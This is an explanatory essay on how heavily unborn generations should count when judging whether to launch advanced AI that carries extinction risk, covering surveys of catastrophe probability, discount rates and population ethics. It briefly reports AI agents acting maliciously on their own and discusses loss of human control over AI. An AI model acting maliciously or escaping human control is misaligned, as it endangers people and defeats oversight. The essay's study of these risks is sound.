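# How much future people should count in judging the risks of AI development

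## The choice facing AI developers and the people it affects

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. They hope it will cure diseases, slow ageing and make the world much richer. It might also cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Whether a company may take that risk on everyone's behalf depends partly on what AI would do and partly on how much people not yet born ("future people") should count in today's decisions, which is an older question in moral philosophy. Future people would lose everything if humanity went extinct, but little if AI arrived a few years late. Counting them can therefore lead to a different answer than counting only people now alive.

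### Launching now or waiting

In the simplest version of the choice, a developer has a powerful AI system ready to launch. If it launches the system today, an existential catastrophe follows with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* things go well and medicine improves enormously. If it waits, safety researchers have time to lower *p*, but people continue to die of disease and old age in the meantime. Waiting makes sense only if *p* falls, and how long to wait depends on how fast it falls and how much harm each year of waiting does.

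Two recent analogies lead to different views on launching advanced AI. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would decline. He notes three differences from releasing a new AI model: nobody knows the odds of a release, the possible gains and losses are vastly greater, and the taxi driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks these differences oblige the developer to show even more restraint than the driver. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares a launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Both writers argue mainly from the interests of people now alive. They differ over what people lose by waiting, which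 is five minutes in the taxi but may be the rest of their life for someone already old or ill.

Treating launch as a single moment is a simplification. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive through many small advances, though he expects the problem to keep the same structure. Häggström argues that a developer who accepts a 2% risk for one release would presumably accept it for the next, and the risks accumulate. At 2% each, the chance of getting through 35 releases is slightly under a half. A developer that waits may also find that a competitor launches first.

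### Where AI stands in late 2026

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes how quickly the choice has become practical. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one again, was a futuristic idea until recently. Conitzer now finds it plausible, given current systems' abilities in programming, mathematics and research, and how long they can work coherently on a task. AI companies are starting to pursue it, and he thinks nobody has a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out.

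In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. Their reason was that each company and each country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Waiting may therefore not be a real option in the launch-or-wait choice until someone makes a coordinated slowdown possible.

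The choice is probably about future AI systems rather than today's. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, according to which today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. However, Scribner also points to recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

### Estimates of the catastrophe probability

Nobody has a scientific method for measuring *p*, so the available estimates are opinions. The best-known come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). One version of the question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5%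 and a mean of 16.2%, which is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

Only 15% of the invited researchers took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, responds in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that four differently worded questions all produced a median of 5% or 10%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that campaigners did not skew the result, but it also raises a doubt about the forecasts, because people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the forecasts as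 rough estimates. They are also three years old, and by October 2025 the group had not published the results of its 2024 round.

Other critics reject the exercise more broadly. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that the questions' framing promotes the idea of an existential threat, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. In mid-2024 they instead asked AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, against about 11% for malicious use, and 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

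The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud or disinformation, which are already happening. The newer survey doesn't have a better sample, either. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. The figures differ because 7,595 out of 99,516 people started the questionnaire, but the analysis uses only 4,260 responses, or 4.3%.

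Answers vary widely between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered nearly the same question that Grace and colleagues had used. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. The audience had chosen to attend, and they answered after more than two years of further AI progress, so the gap between them and the earlier respondents has several possible causes.

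Individual experts disagree even more. In Scribner's collection, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of such a disaster at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, says 10–20% but adds that any such number is a wild guess. Some of these experts mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Scribner also includes expert estimates of about 21% for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030, but a catastrophe in that study could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of the end of humanity.

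Some recent surveys ask respondents whether to proceed with AI development instead of asking for a probability. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security practitioners, 61% put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers would slow or stop frontier development. Such answers combine a belief about *p* with a view of how much risk is tolerable, and only the belief about *p* is a forecast. It therefore seems wiser to ask what follows if *p* is 1%, 5% or 20% than to settle on one value.

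### Three groups of people

The United Nations estimates that about 8.2 billion people were alive in 2025 and that roughly 132 million are born each year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, which matches the UN's estimate. The population therefore grows by about 70 million a year and is nearer 8.3 billion by the end of 2026, a difference too small to affect any of the arguments.

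Suppose that a company launches a system in 2027 and that this leads to human extinction in 2037. The event divides humanity into three groups:

- **People alive today.** Some 600 million of them would have died of ordinary causes by 2037. The catastrophe kills the rest.
- **People born in the interval.** At current birth rates there would be about 1.3 billion of them, none older than ten. They exist, and the catastrophe kills them as well.
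- **Later generations.** These are all the people who would have been born after 2037. They never exist, so the catastrophe excludes them without killing them. Whether that wrongs them, or is bad in some other way, is a matter of long dispute.

The size of the middle group, those born after the launch but before the disaster ends, depends on how long the disaster takes. It includes hardly anyone if an AI system kills everyone within days of its launch, but nearly all the victims if humans lose control gradually over a century.

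A delay affects the same groups very unevenly. Each year of delay means up to 62 million deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented, nearly all among people alive today, especially the old and the sick. This is an upper limit because it assumes that a successful launch would stop all deaths at once, whereas treatments take time to develop and reach people. People born during a short delay are young when the benefits arrive, so most of them lose little. Later generations are born after the delay and have the new medicine from birth.

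Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence also faces some continuing existential risk, which seems likely to grow as other powerful technologies appear and which a well-behaved superintelligence could reduce. If he is right, a long delay endangers later generations as well as people alive today. Never building superintelligence would also leave later generations worse off, if it is as beneficial as its supporters hope.

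The usual way to measure the risk is by expected value, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive today amounts to 82 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Häggström does the same calculation for a one-in-a-million chance and gets 8,000 deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not regard this as conclusive, since decision theorists have long disagreed about multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss. Counting future people makes this problem more acute, because there could be so many of them.

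### The terms of the dispute

The weight on future people is how much one future life counts in a decision if a life today counts as 1. It has two parts, which are easy to confuse. One depends on when a person lives, and the other on whether the person's existence is *settled*, meaning that they will exist whatever is decided.

A discount rate is the percentage by which a cost or benefit counts for less with each year of delay. At 3% a year, a benefit 24 years away counts for about half as much as the same benefit today. People discount for several reasons, including that the benefit may never arrive and that its recipients may be richer by then and need it less. Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later.

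Moral theories disagree about the second part. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so preventing a person's existence wrongs nobody. On the total view, the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it, and a happy life that never happens is a loss like any other. A present-only count is narrower than either because it includes only the interests of people alive today. Before any discount for time, the three views treat the groups as follows:

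| | People alive today | People born in the interval | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-only count | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Person-affecting view | Included | Included, if they will exist either way | Left out |
| Total view | Included | Included | Included |

Longtermism holds that effects on the far future are a key consideration, or even the main one, in what we ought to do now. It does not follow from the total view alone, because one must also believe that the future could be very large and that present actions can predictably change it. Häggström traces the idea to the philosopher Derek Parfit and to earlier work by Bostrom, both of whom stressed that killing everyone also prevents all the generations that would have followed. Häggström has some sympathy with longtermism but has come to think it an impractical detour in arguments about AI, because the threat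 to people now alive is reason enough to act. His argument works only if the risk is unacceptable even when we count only people now alive, and Bostrom denies that it always is.

The weight given to a future person can depend on when they will be born and on whether their existence is settled. A catastrophe in 2060 would kill a child due to be born in 2050, while a catastrophe in 2040 would prevent the birth. Any discount for the date of birth is the same in both cases, so only the discount for unsettled existence can differ. Someone with no time preference may still give the child full weight in the first case and none in the second. An economist who counts every future person may instead discount the child equally in both cases because of the distance in time. Someone who applies both discounts multiplies them. If each halves the weight, the child in the second case has a quarter of the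 weight of a person alive today.

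## Whether later lives should count for less

Governments and economists routinely mark down future costs and benefits, often by 2% to 7% a year. Much of that markdown has nothing to do with how much future people matter. A formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey separates the reasons for it:

discount rate = ρ + μ × g

Here ρ is pure time preference, the yearly discount applied to well-being only because it comes later. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and μ is the curvature of utility, or how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone with twice the income. In their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* for the UK Treasury, the economists Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 1.25 for μ, 1.5% for g and 0.5% for ρ. These values give a discount rate of 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5%, or about 2.4% a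 year, before any adjustment for risk.

The growth part of the formula discounts money. If people in 2100 are much richer than we are, an extra pound will improve their lives less than it would improve ours, but their pain and deaths will be no less bad. If they are poorer, g is negative and later pounds count for more. Only ρ discounts people themselves. Until 2026 the UK government made the same distinction by leaving the growth part out of its discount rate for health, which was 1.5% instead of the usual 3.5%.

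An AI catastrophe would kill people as well as destroy wealth, so ρ is the discount that matters most here. It applies between people who live at different times, and is separate from any discount a person applies to their own later years.

### What compounding does

The discount compounds each year, so a small rate has a large effect over centuries. At a rate of ρ, one life today counts for as much as (1 + ρ)<sup>t</sup> lives t years from now. At 3%, one life today counts for as much as about 19 lives in 100 years or about 2.6 million in 500. At 1%, the figures are about 2.7 and 145.

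The same arithmetic gives the combined weight of everybody still to be born. Suppose that B people are born every year for ever, and that each counts as one life, marked down to the year of birth. Next year's births then have a weight of B/(1 + ρ), those of the year after B/(1 + ρ)², and so on. Each term is the previous one divided by 1 + ρ, so the terms form a geometric series with a simple sum:

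B/(1 + ρ) + B/(1 + ρ)² + B/(1 + ρ)³ + … = B/ρ

With 132 million births a year, the current figure, the results are as follows:

| Pure time preference | Lives in 100 years that equal one today | Lives in 500 years that equal one today | Weighted number of future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 19 | 2.6 million | 4.4 billion |
| 1.5% | 4.4 | 1,700 | 8.8 billion |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 | 13 billion |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 12 | 26 billion |
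| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 132 billion |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, all future generations together weigh about half as much as the 8.2 billion people alive today. The two groups weigh the same at about 1.6%, and at 0.1% future people weigh 16 times as much. At 3%, about 95% of future people's weight belongs to those born within the next century, so it hardly matters whether humanity would otherwise last for 200 years or a million. At 0.1%, that share is less than a tenth.

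These totals assume constant births. If births halved now and stayed at that level, every total would halve. If births grew at a rate of n a year, the sum would be B/(ρ − n), which becomes infinite once n reaches the discount rate ρ. With no discount, even constant births add up without limit. The totals also assume that humanity is certain to survive, and that a person who may or may not come to exist counts as much as anyone else born in the same year.

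### The dispute over pure time preference

The case against any pure time preference is older than the formula. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that, from an impartial point of view, the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. He allowed one exception, that effects on later people, and even their existence, are less certain. Ramsey himself called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination.

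Parfit agreed, and he and the economist Tyler Cowen argued the point at length in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They ask the reader to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. With a discount rate of even 1% a year, over 2,000 years her dessert could outweigh hundreds of millions of equally good desserts today, so a small benefit to her could justify a modern death. Cowen and Parfit accept that people often have other reasons to give later effects less weight, such as uncertainty, growing wealth or the return on money invested now. But none of these reasons gets stronger by a fixed percentage each year, so Cowen and Parfit think each should be counted separately, where it applies.

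A common reply is that people may favour those close to them. In the technical annexes to their review, Freeman and Groom cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought a generation may give some priority to its own members while still having duties to later ones. Many people seem to feel this way. In *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024) asked Swedish adults to divide resources between generations, and the participants gave less to each later one.

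Special ties don't fit a constant yearly discount rate well, though. Parents may care more about their children than about their great-great-grandchildren, but hardly anyone has closer ties to strangers 500 years away than to strangers 600 years away. Yet at a 3% rate, the strangers in 500 years count 19 times as much. Parfit also argued that favouring one's own people is more acceptable when handing out benefits than when causing serious harm. A government may spend more on its own citizens' health than on foreigners', but if its nuclear tests spread fallout, it must not treat foreign deaths as less important. Exposing future people to a lethal risk is more like spreading fallout than like spending less on their health.

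Another objection, raised by the economist Partha Dasgupta among others, is that a rate near zero would require very large sacrifices from people alive now. Money invested today can benefit every later generation, so if they all count equally, it seems that the present generation should save almost everything. In the simplest growth model, if wealth earns a steady 4% a year and μ is 1, the best plan is to consume a fraction ρ of total wealth each year. If ρ is 0.1%, people consume 0.1% of their wealth, which is 2.5% of their income, and save the rest, even though their descendants will be far richer.

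The result depends heavily on μ. In the same model, raising μ from 1 to 2 cuts saving to about half of income, because extra wealth for rich descendants then does much less good. Cowen and Parfit answer more generally that morality may limit how much any generation has to give up for others. Such a limit protects people alive today without treating later people as less important. Freeman and Groom discuss a similar proposal to keep ρ at zero and check separately whether the burden on the present generation is fair. They worry that governments might not make that check reliably, in which case a small positive ρ could be a rough safeguard.

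Counting every generation equally also creates a mathematical problem if the future has no end. Two very different futures can both have infinite total well-being, so adding up well-being cannot show which is better. The economist Tjalling Koopmans proved in 1960 that any ranking of endless futures that meets certain plausible conditions must favour earlier well-being. One of these conditions is that the ranking of two futures stays the same if both start a year later. Freeman and Groom point out that this result is not a moral argument. It shows that treating generations equally over an infinite future requires giving up at least one of the other conditions. The problem disappears if humanity faces a fixed chance of dying out each year and the population does not grow, since the expected total is then finite even when ρ is zero.

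Freeman and Groom test both positions with the example of a hospital. In a world without growth or risk, someone with a ρ of zero has no reason to prefer a hospital today to the same hospital in 1,000 years, which seems odd. At a ρ of 0.5%, one hospital today is worth about the same as two in 140 years. They think one should obviously build the hospital now in that case too, so a modest ρ also conflicts with intuition.

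Other economists infer ρ from financial markets and commonly arrive at 1% to 1.5%. But people not yet born cannot trade in those markets. Living people's savings can also understate how much they care about the future, because each family saves for its own descendants and ignores the benefit to others who care about those descendants.

Experts disagree, but they mostly recommend low values. In a 2018 survey of economists, the mean recommended ρ was 1.1%, the median was 0.5% and the most common answer was zero. In a later survey, the median among philosophers was zero. Freeman and Groom choose 0.5% for the UK but concede that the most direct moral argument favours zero. The case for zero looks stronger for catastrophic risks than for public spending in general. The arguments about savings and infinite sums are reasons to limit sacrifices or to handle infinity with care, but neither is a reason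 to think a death in 2100 is less bad than a death today.

### The chance of extinction as a discount rate

To make Sidgwick's exception for uncertainty precise, suppose that humanity has the same small chance *h* of dying out each year. The chance that anyone is still alive after *t* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>, so the expected value of a benefit falls by a fraction *h* for each year it is delayed, as it would under a discount rate of *h*. If ρ is zero and *h* is 0.1%, the expected number of future births is about 132 billion, the same as the weighted number when ρ is 0.1%.

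The two discounts give the same number for different reasons. Pure time preference counts later people for less even if they are certain to exist. The discount for extinction risk reflects only the chance that they won't exist, and counts them in full if they do.

Economists have estimated this risk very differently. The Stern Review, a 2007 report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1% a year, which implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. An older British estimate of 1% a year implies a 63% chance. Freeman and Groom think 1% is rather large, and note that dividing yearly deaths in the UK by its population gives a similar number. That calculation doesn't measure the risk of extinction, because other people replace those who die.

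They illustrate this with two societies of constant size and equal well-being. In one, everyone dies at 65 and a baby immediately takes their place, while in the other this happens at 70. Discounting for individual deaths would make the first society's future less valuable, even though it contains as much well-being. Only the risk that the society itself will end should reduce the expected total well-being.

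*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models the same distinction. In each period, every person has a chance *m* of dying of ordinary causes, and everyone has a chance *M* of dying together in an extinction. The model has no pure time preference, so any discounting comes from the risk of death. Purely selfish people multiply the value of a benefit by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) for each period they wait, and do not care which kind of death they face. People who care equally about all their descendants multiply it by 1 − *M* if the population is constant, because births make up for ordinary deaths but not for extinction.

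Learning that extinction is more likely can therefore make altruistic people much less patient. About 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. If people come to believe that *M* is 1% instead of 0.1%, a selfish person's discount rate in the model roughly doubles, from about 0.9% to 1.8%, while an altruist's rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

Growiec and Prettner use this to derive their paradox, that a higher risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. They argue that acknowledging a high risk makes people focus on the present, which makes long-term investments less attractive, including investments in preventing extinction. They offer this as one explanation of why societies spend too little on preventing pandemics, climate change and AI catastrophes.

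They allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. This exception covers many cases, because nobody has much reason to pay for prevention that they expect to fail. How much of the paradox remains depends on the kind of risk, as simple arithmetic can show. If the population is constant and one year of humanity's well-being counts as one unit, then at a yearly extinction risk of *M* the expected future is worth 1/*M* units, which is 1,000 units at 0.1% and 100 at 1%.

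A sea wall that will be needed in 100 years does not reduce the risk of extinction. Its expected value falls from about 90% to 37% of its full value as *M* rises from 0.1% to 1%, so the paradox holds for investments of this kind.

Now suppose a measure removes all extinction risk for one year, after which the risk returns to its old level. The gain is the chance of extinction that year times the value of the future, or *M* × 1/*M*, which is always one unit. A higher risk makes the measure more likely to save humanity but also shortens the future it saves, and the two effects cancel out. If the measure can only lower the risk by a fixed amount, such as 0.1 percentage points for one year, a weaker version of the paradox remains, because the gain is one unit when *M* is 0.1% but a tenth of a unit when *M* is 1%.

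The opposite is true of a danger that comes only once, where a higher estimate of the risk gives more reason to reduce it. Suppose that launching a superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the yearly risk afterwards is 0.1%, so that surviving the launch is worth an expected 1,000 years of humanity's well-being. Halving the launch risk to 5% then gains 5% of that, or 50 years. Someone who puts the launch risk at 20% would expect halving it to gain 100 years, while someone who thinks the launch carries no risk would expect no gain.

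The paradox is therefore weakest for a single dangerous transition, which is how Bostrom describes the arrival of superintelligence. It is stronger if AI companies keep releasing risky systems indefinitely, as Häggström fears. Even then, permanently cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% would raise the value of the future from 100 units to 1,000. Growiec and Prettner may still be right that people who expect doom lose interest in the long term, but they support this psychological claim only with a model and offer no behavioural evidence.

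Freeman and Groom reach a compatible conclusion about public policy. Adding extinction risk to the discount rate works only if the risk is constant and the government cannot change it. Where policy can affect the risk, they recommend modelling it directly. A discount rate that includes the chance of an AI catastrophe would treat that chance as fixed, even though a developer's decision might change it.

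### What official discount rates are for

The UK government has just lowered its standard inflation-adjusted discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported the announcement in September, and the Chancellor confirmed the change in the Budget, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The rate is part of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the guidance that government departments must follow to weigh the costs, benefits and risks of their options when they propose significant public spending, typically on roads, hospitals and flood defences.

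The old 3.5% consisted of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for catastrophic risk. To reach the 3% they recommended, Freeman and Groom instead start from a risk-free rate of 2%, based partly on the Ramsey formula and partly on government bond yields, a survey of experts and other countries' practice. They then add 1% because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well and people need the benefits least.

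Protection against disasters, by contrast, is most valuable when things go badly, so Freeman and Groom recommend a starting rate of 1.5% for projects such as pandemic preparedness. They recommend lowering both rates over time because long-run growth is uncertain. On their schedules, a benefit in 100 years counts for about a thirteenth of its full value if it comes from a standard project, and about a third if it comes from disaster protection.

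US agencies use higher rates for judging regulations. Circular A-4, which the White House budget office issued in 2003, calls for calculations at both 3% and 7%. The lower rate reflects what savers earned on government bonds, and the higher one the average return on private capital before tax. The Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2% in 2023, but an executive order in January 2025 restored the 2003 version. That version also lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations.

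Neither government designed its standard rate for a decision that might end humanity. Since 2018, HM Treasury has limited its calculations to 125 years, which leaves out nearly everyone who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Freeman and Groom advise against relying on a standard rate for projects that have longer effects or would transform the economy, and recommend a full analysis of people's well-being instead.

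It would also be a mistake to use an official discount rate as the weight on future people. Treating the UK's 3% as pure time preference gives 4.4 billion weighted future people, about half the number alive today. But Freeman and Groom recommend a pure time preference of 0.5%, which gives 26 billion, about three times the number alive today.

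## Whether people who may never be born count

Pure time preference does not settle whether someone counts at all if today's decision determines whether they will ever exist. The question is unavoidable for extinction, because most of the people affected would never be born.

### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". He seems to have been right about most people. In a British survey reported in *The Psychologist*, fewer than a quarter of participants agreed with him when given a similar comparison, with 80% in place of 99%.

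Of today's 8.2 billion people, the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion, and the total war would kill another 82 million. If only people alive today count, the first gap is 99 times as large as the second. The total view adds to the second gap everyone who would have descended from the 82 million survivors. If those descendants would eventually outnumber the people whom the 99% war kills or prevents from being born, the second gap is larger. Parfit expected that they would, since the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

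On a person-affecting view, the descendants don't count, and the first gap is again the larger one. A high pure time preference can give the same result even on the total view. At 3% a year, the weighted total of future people is 4.4 billion, which is less than the 8.1 billion deaths in the first gap.

### How a policy changes who is born

Person-affecting views face what Parfit called the non-identity problem, even in cases where humanity survives. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, a different child would have been born. When people conceive depends on whom they meet, where they work and what they do on a given evening. A policy that changes these things for millions of people also changes which children they have, and so who is born in later generations.

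*Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (Pummer 2024) illustrates the problem with a policy to cut carbon emissions that is slightly worse for everyone alive now but gives people two centuries from now much better lives. By then, however, entirely different people would exist depending on whether we adopted the policy. If we carry on polluting, the people of that time cannot complain that we made them worse off, provided that their lives are worth living, because they would never have been born without the pollution.

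The arrival of powerful AI would change jobs, incomes and daily life at least as much. At current birth rates, about 100 million children are in the womb at any moment, and a decision made today cannot change who they are. But nearly everyone born some decades later would be a different person under a different policy.

Suppose a company launches a system in 2027 that leads to a catastrophe in 2080, which a delay would have prevented. The catastrophe kills a woman born in 2050. If the company had waited, her parents would have had a different child or never met, and she would never have existed. Her 30 years were worth living, so the launch did not leave her worse off. The same holds for nearly everyone of her generation. On a strict person-affecting view, their deaths therefore count for nothing in the decision to launch, even if it is certain in 2027 that the catastrophe will happen.

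Parfit thought there must be a moral objection to such choices but could not find the principle behind it. He even wrote that people deciding on nuclear energy should, if possible, not learn of the problem, because they would choose better if they falsely believed that a risky policy was against the interests of its later victims.

The problem does not affect every decision that harms people in the distant future. In Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands. Checking the tank would not have changed who was born, so the technician has harmed particular people in the ordinary sense. An AI engineer who skips a safety check on a system already in use may be in the same position, if the check would have made no difference to anyone's daily life. The choice between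 launching now and waiting ten years is different because it would affect who is born.

Decker's *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses non-identity to argue for building advanced AI. Decker says there is no definite group of future people to ask whether they accept the risk, because the smallest change would replace those who would live in a world without advanced AI with others. Decker adds that it is more responsible to go by the preferences of the living. The first point is correct, but it doesn't establish the second. A government building a school has reason to make the roof safe even though it doesn't know which children will attend.

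### Killed later or never conceived

Many people feel that preventing a birth is very different from letting a child be born and then killing it. If an AI launched in 2027 leads to human extinction in 2037, one could count only the victims who were alive at the launch, add the children born between the launch and the extinction, or also add all the later generations who would never be born.

Counting everyone alive in 2037, but nobody born later, is probably closest to how most people think of a mass killing. A strict person-affecting view excludes some of these people, because the launch affects who is conceived. Of the children born between 2027 and 2037, it includes at most the 100 million or so who were already in the womb in 2027.

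One way to include future children is to count everyone who will in fact exist. Bostrom (2003) describes a person-affecting version of utilitarianism in which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now and people who will come to exist. But who belongs to the second group depends on which option is chosen.

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, proposes a more precise rule, that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in the outcome at some time. A child born in 2030 and killed in 2037 has suffered a loss if another available choice would have given the same child a longer life. That choice could be a launch on the same day with better safeguards, if these left daily life unchanged until 2037. The child's death can then count against the careless launch, even when that launch is compared with a delay under which the child is never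 born. People who are never conceived have no losses that count. But if no safer launch was possible, the child's early death isn't a loss in Roberts's sense, and the non-identity problem returns.

### Extinction under the main moral views

On the total view, extinction is bad to the extent that it prevents well-being, so it is an enormous loss if future lives would be good on balance, but a benefit if they would be bad. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) reviews the reasons for pessimism. The philosopher David Benatar thinks that human lives contain too much suffering to be worth starting, and others argue that humans cause so much animal suffering that their extinction might be desirable. Parfit believed that our descendants might make the future very good, but Mogensen observes that this is much weaker than claiming that they will.

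A well-known objection to the total view is that it leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives, because its small amounts of well-being add up to more. Defenders can answer that known ways of avoiding this conclusion have serious problems too. The judgement about extinction also doesn't depend on this conclusion, since it involves comparing good lives with no lives.

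Pummer objects that total utilitarianism would demand too much, because it could require everyone now alive to make enormous sacrifices so that the far future contains 10<sup>40</sup> happy people instead of 10<sup>20</sup>. This objection applies to the duty to always produce the best outcome, which total utilitarians add to the total view's ranking of outcomes by total well-being. Someone can accept the ranking and still limit what the living must give up. Extinction would still be a serious matter under such a limit, and avoiding a reckless launch may require far less of people alive today than Pummer's example does.

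**Critical-level views** subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each life's score before adding the scores up. Suppose the critical level is 20 and any life worth living scores above zero. A life at 80 then adds 60 to the total, while a life at 10 takes away 10. Extinction is bad only if future lives would on average be above the critical level. This avoids the original Repugnant Conclusion, because adding lives barely worth living no longer makes the world better.

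Parfit considered a milder version, in which lives worth living but below the level make an outcome neither better nor worse. Suppose that in some future, for every person with a life of suffering, ten billion people have lives worth living that fall just short of the level. The sufferers make the outcome worse and nobody makes it better, so it would be better if there were no future people. Setting the level lower makes this result less absurd, but then an enormous population with lives just above the level can be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit thought both results implausible, though less so than the conclusions they replaced.

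On **strict person-affecting views**, extinction is bad only because of what it does to people whose existence doesn't depend on the choice. A violent extinction is terrible on such a view, but a painless end to reproduction need not be. *Against Person Affecting Views* (2009) gives the example of mass sterilisation, where life goes on but no new generations follow. Roberts discusses a case by the philosopher Jonathan Glover that removes any unhappiness as well. Everyone takes a pill that makes them infertile but raises their own well-being as high as it can go, say from 8 to 10. The pill is better for everybody who exists, so on a strict view taking it is better.

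The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that taking the pill would make things worse, and that the explanation must refer to the people who would otherwise have had good lives. Roberts replies that these people can matter even if not all of their losses do. On her view, a future without them is neither better nor worse than one with them, if all else is equal and no available option would have been better still for them. Whether this is an acceptable answer to Glover's case depends largely on intuition.

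Strict views also have difficulties that do not depend on intuitions about extinction. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, calls them "narrow" views and tests them with three options:

| Option | Amy's well-being | Bobby's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Create Amy only | 1 | Never exists |
| Create Bobby only | Never exists | 100 |
| Create both | 10 | 10 |

If the only options are to create Amy with well-being of 1 or Bobby with well-being of 100, a strict view permits either. Adding a third option, creating both at 10, makes it hard to say which choices are permissible. If creating Amy alone is still permissible, one may leave her at 1 when she could have been at 10 alongside another person with a good life. If creating both is permissible, one may cut Bobby's well-being from 100 to 10 just to add Amy's mediocre life. And if only creating Bobby is permissible,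 then adding an option that nobody may choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

A defender could accept the last result and explain it by saying that Amy has a complaint, since she could now have had a better life. Thornley answers that creating Bobby instead would not help Amy, because she would then never exist. This makes strict views look unstable, but a supporter who accepts some odd rankings can still hold them.

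**Wide person-affecting views** also leave people free not to create happy lives. But when one person or another will exist either way, these views require choosing the one who would be better off. This deals with Pummer's carbon example and gives people reason to care about the quality of life in 2080, whoever is alive then. On these views, extinction itself is still bad only for people who exist in any case.

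Thornley objects to wide views by splitting one choice into two. Someone first decides whether to create Amy with wellbeing of 1, and later whether to create Bobby with wellbeing of 100. If they may choose either way each time, they may create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, which a wide view forbids when the two decisions are made as one. To forbid it here too, a wide view would have to make what they may do about Bobby depend on whether they had created Amy.

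One attempt at a consistent person-affecting view is Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, which pairs people in one outcome with different people in another. A badly-off Amy can then count as harmed because her counterpart Bobby would have been better off. Meacham argues that this solves the non-identity problem and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses imaginary cases in which one person divides into two to argue that person-affecting views either share the problems of impersonal views, such as the total view, or are not very person-affecting.

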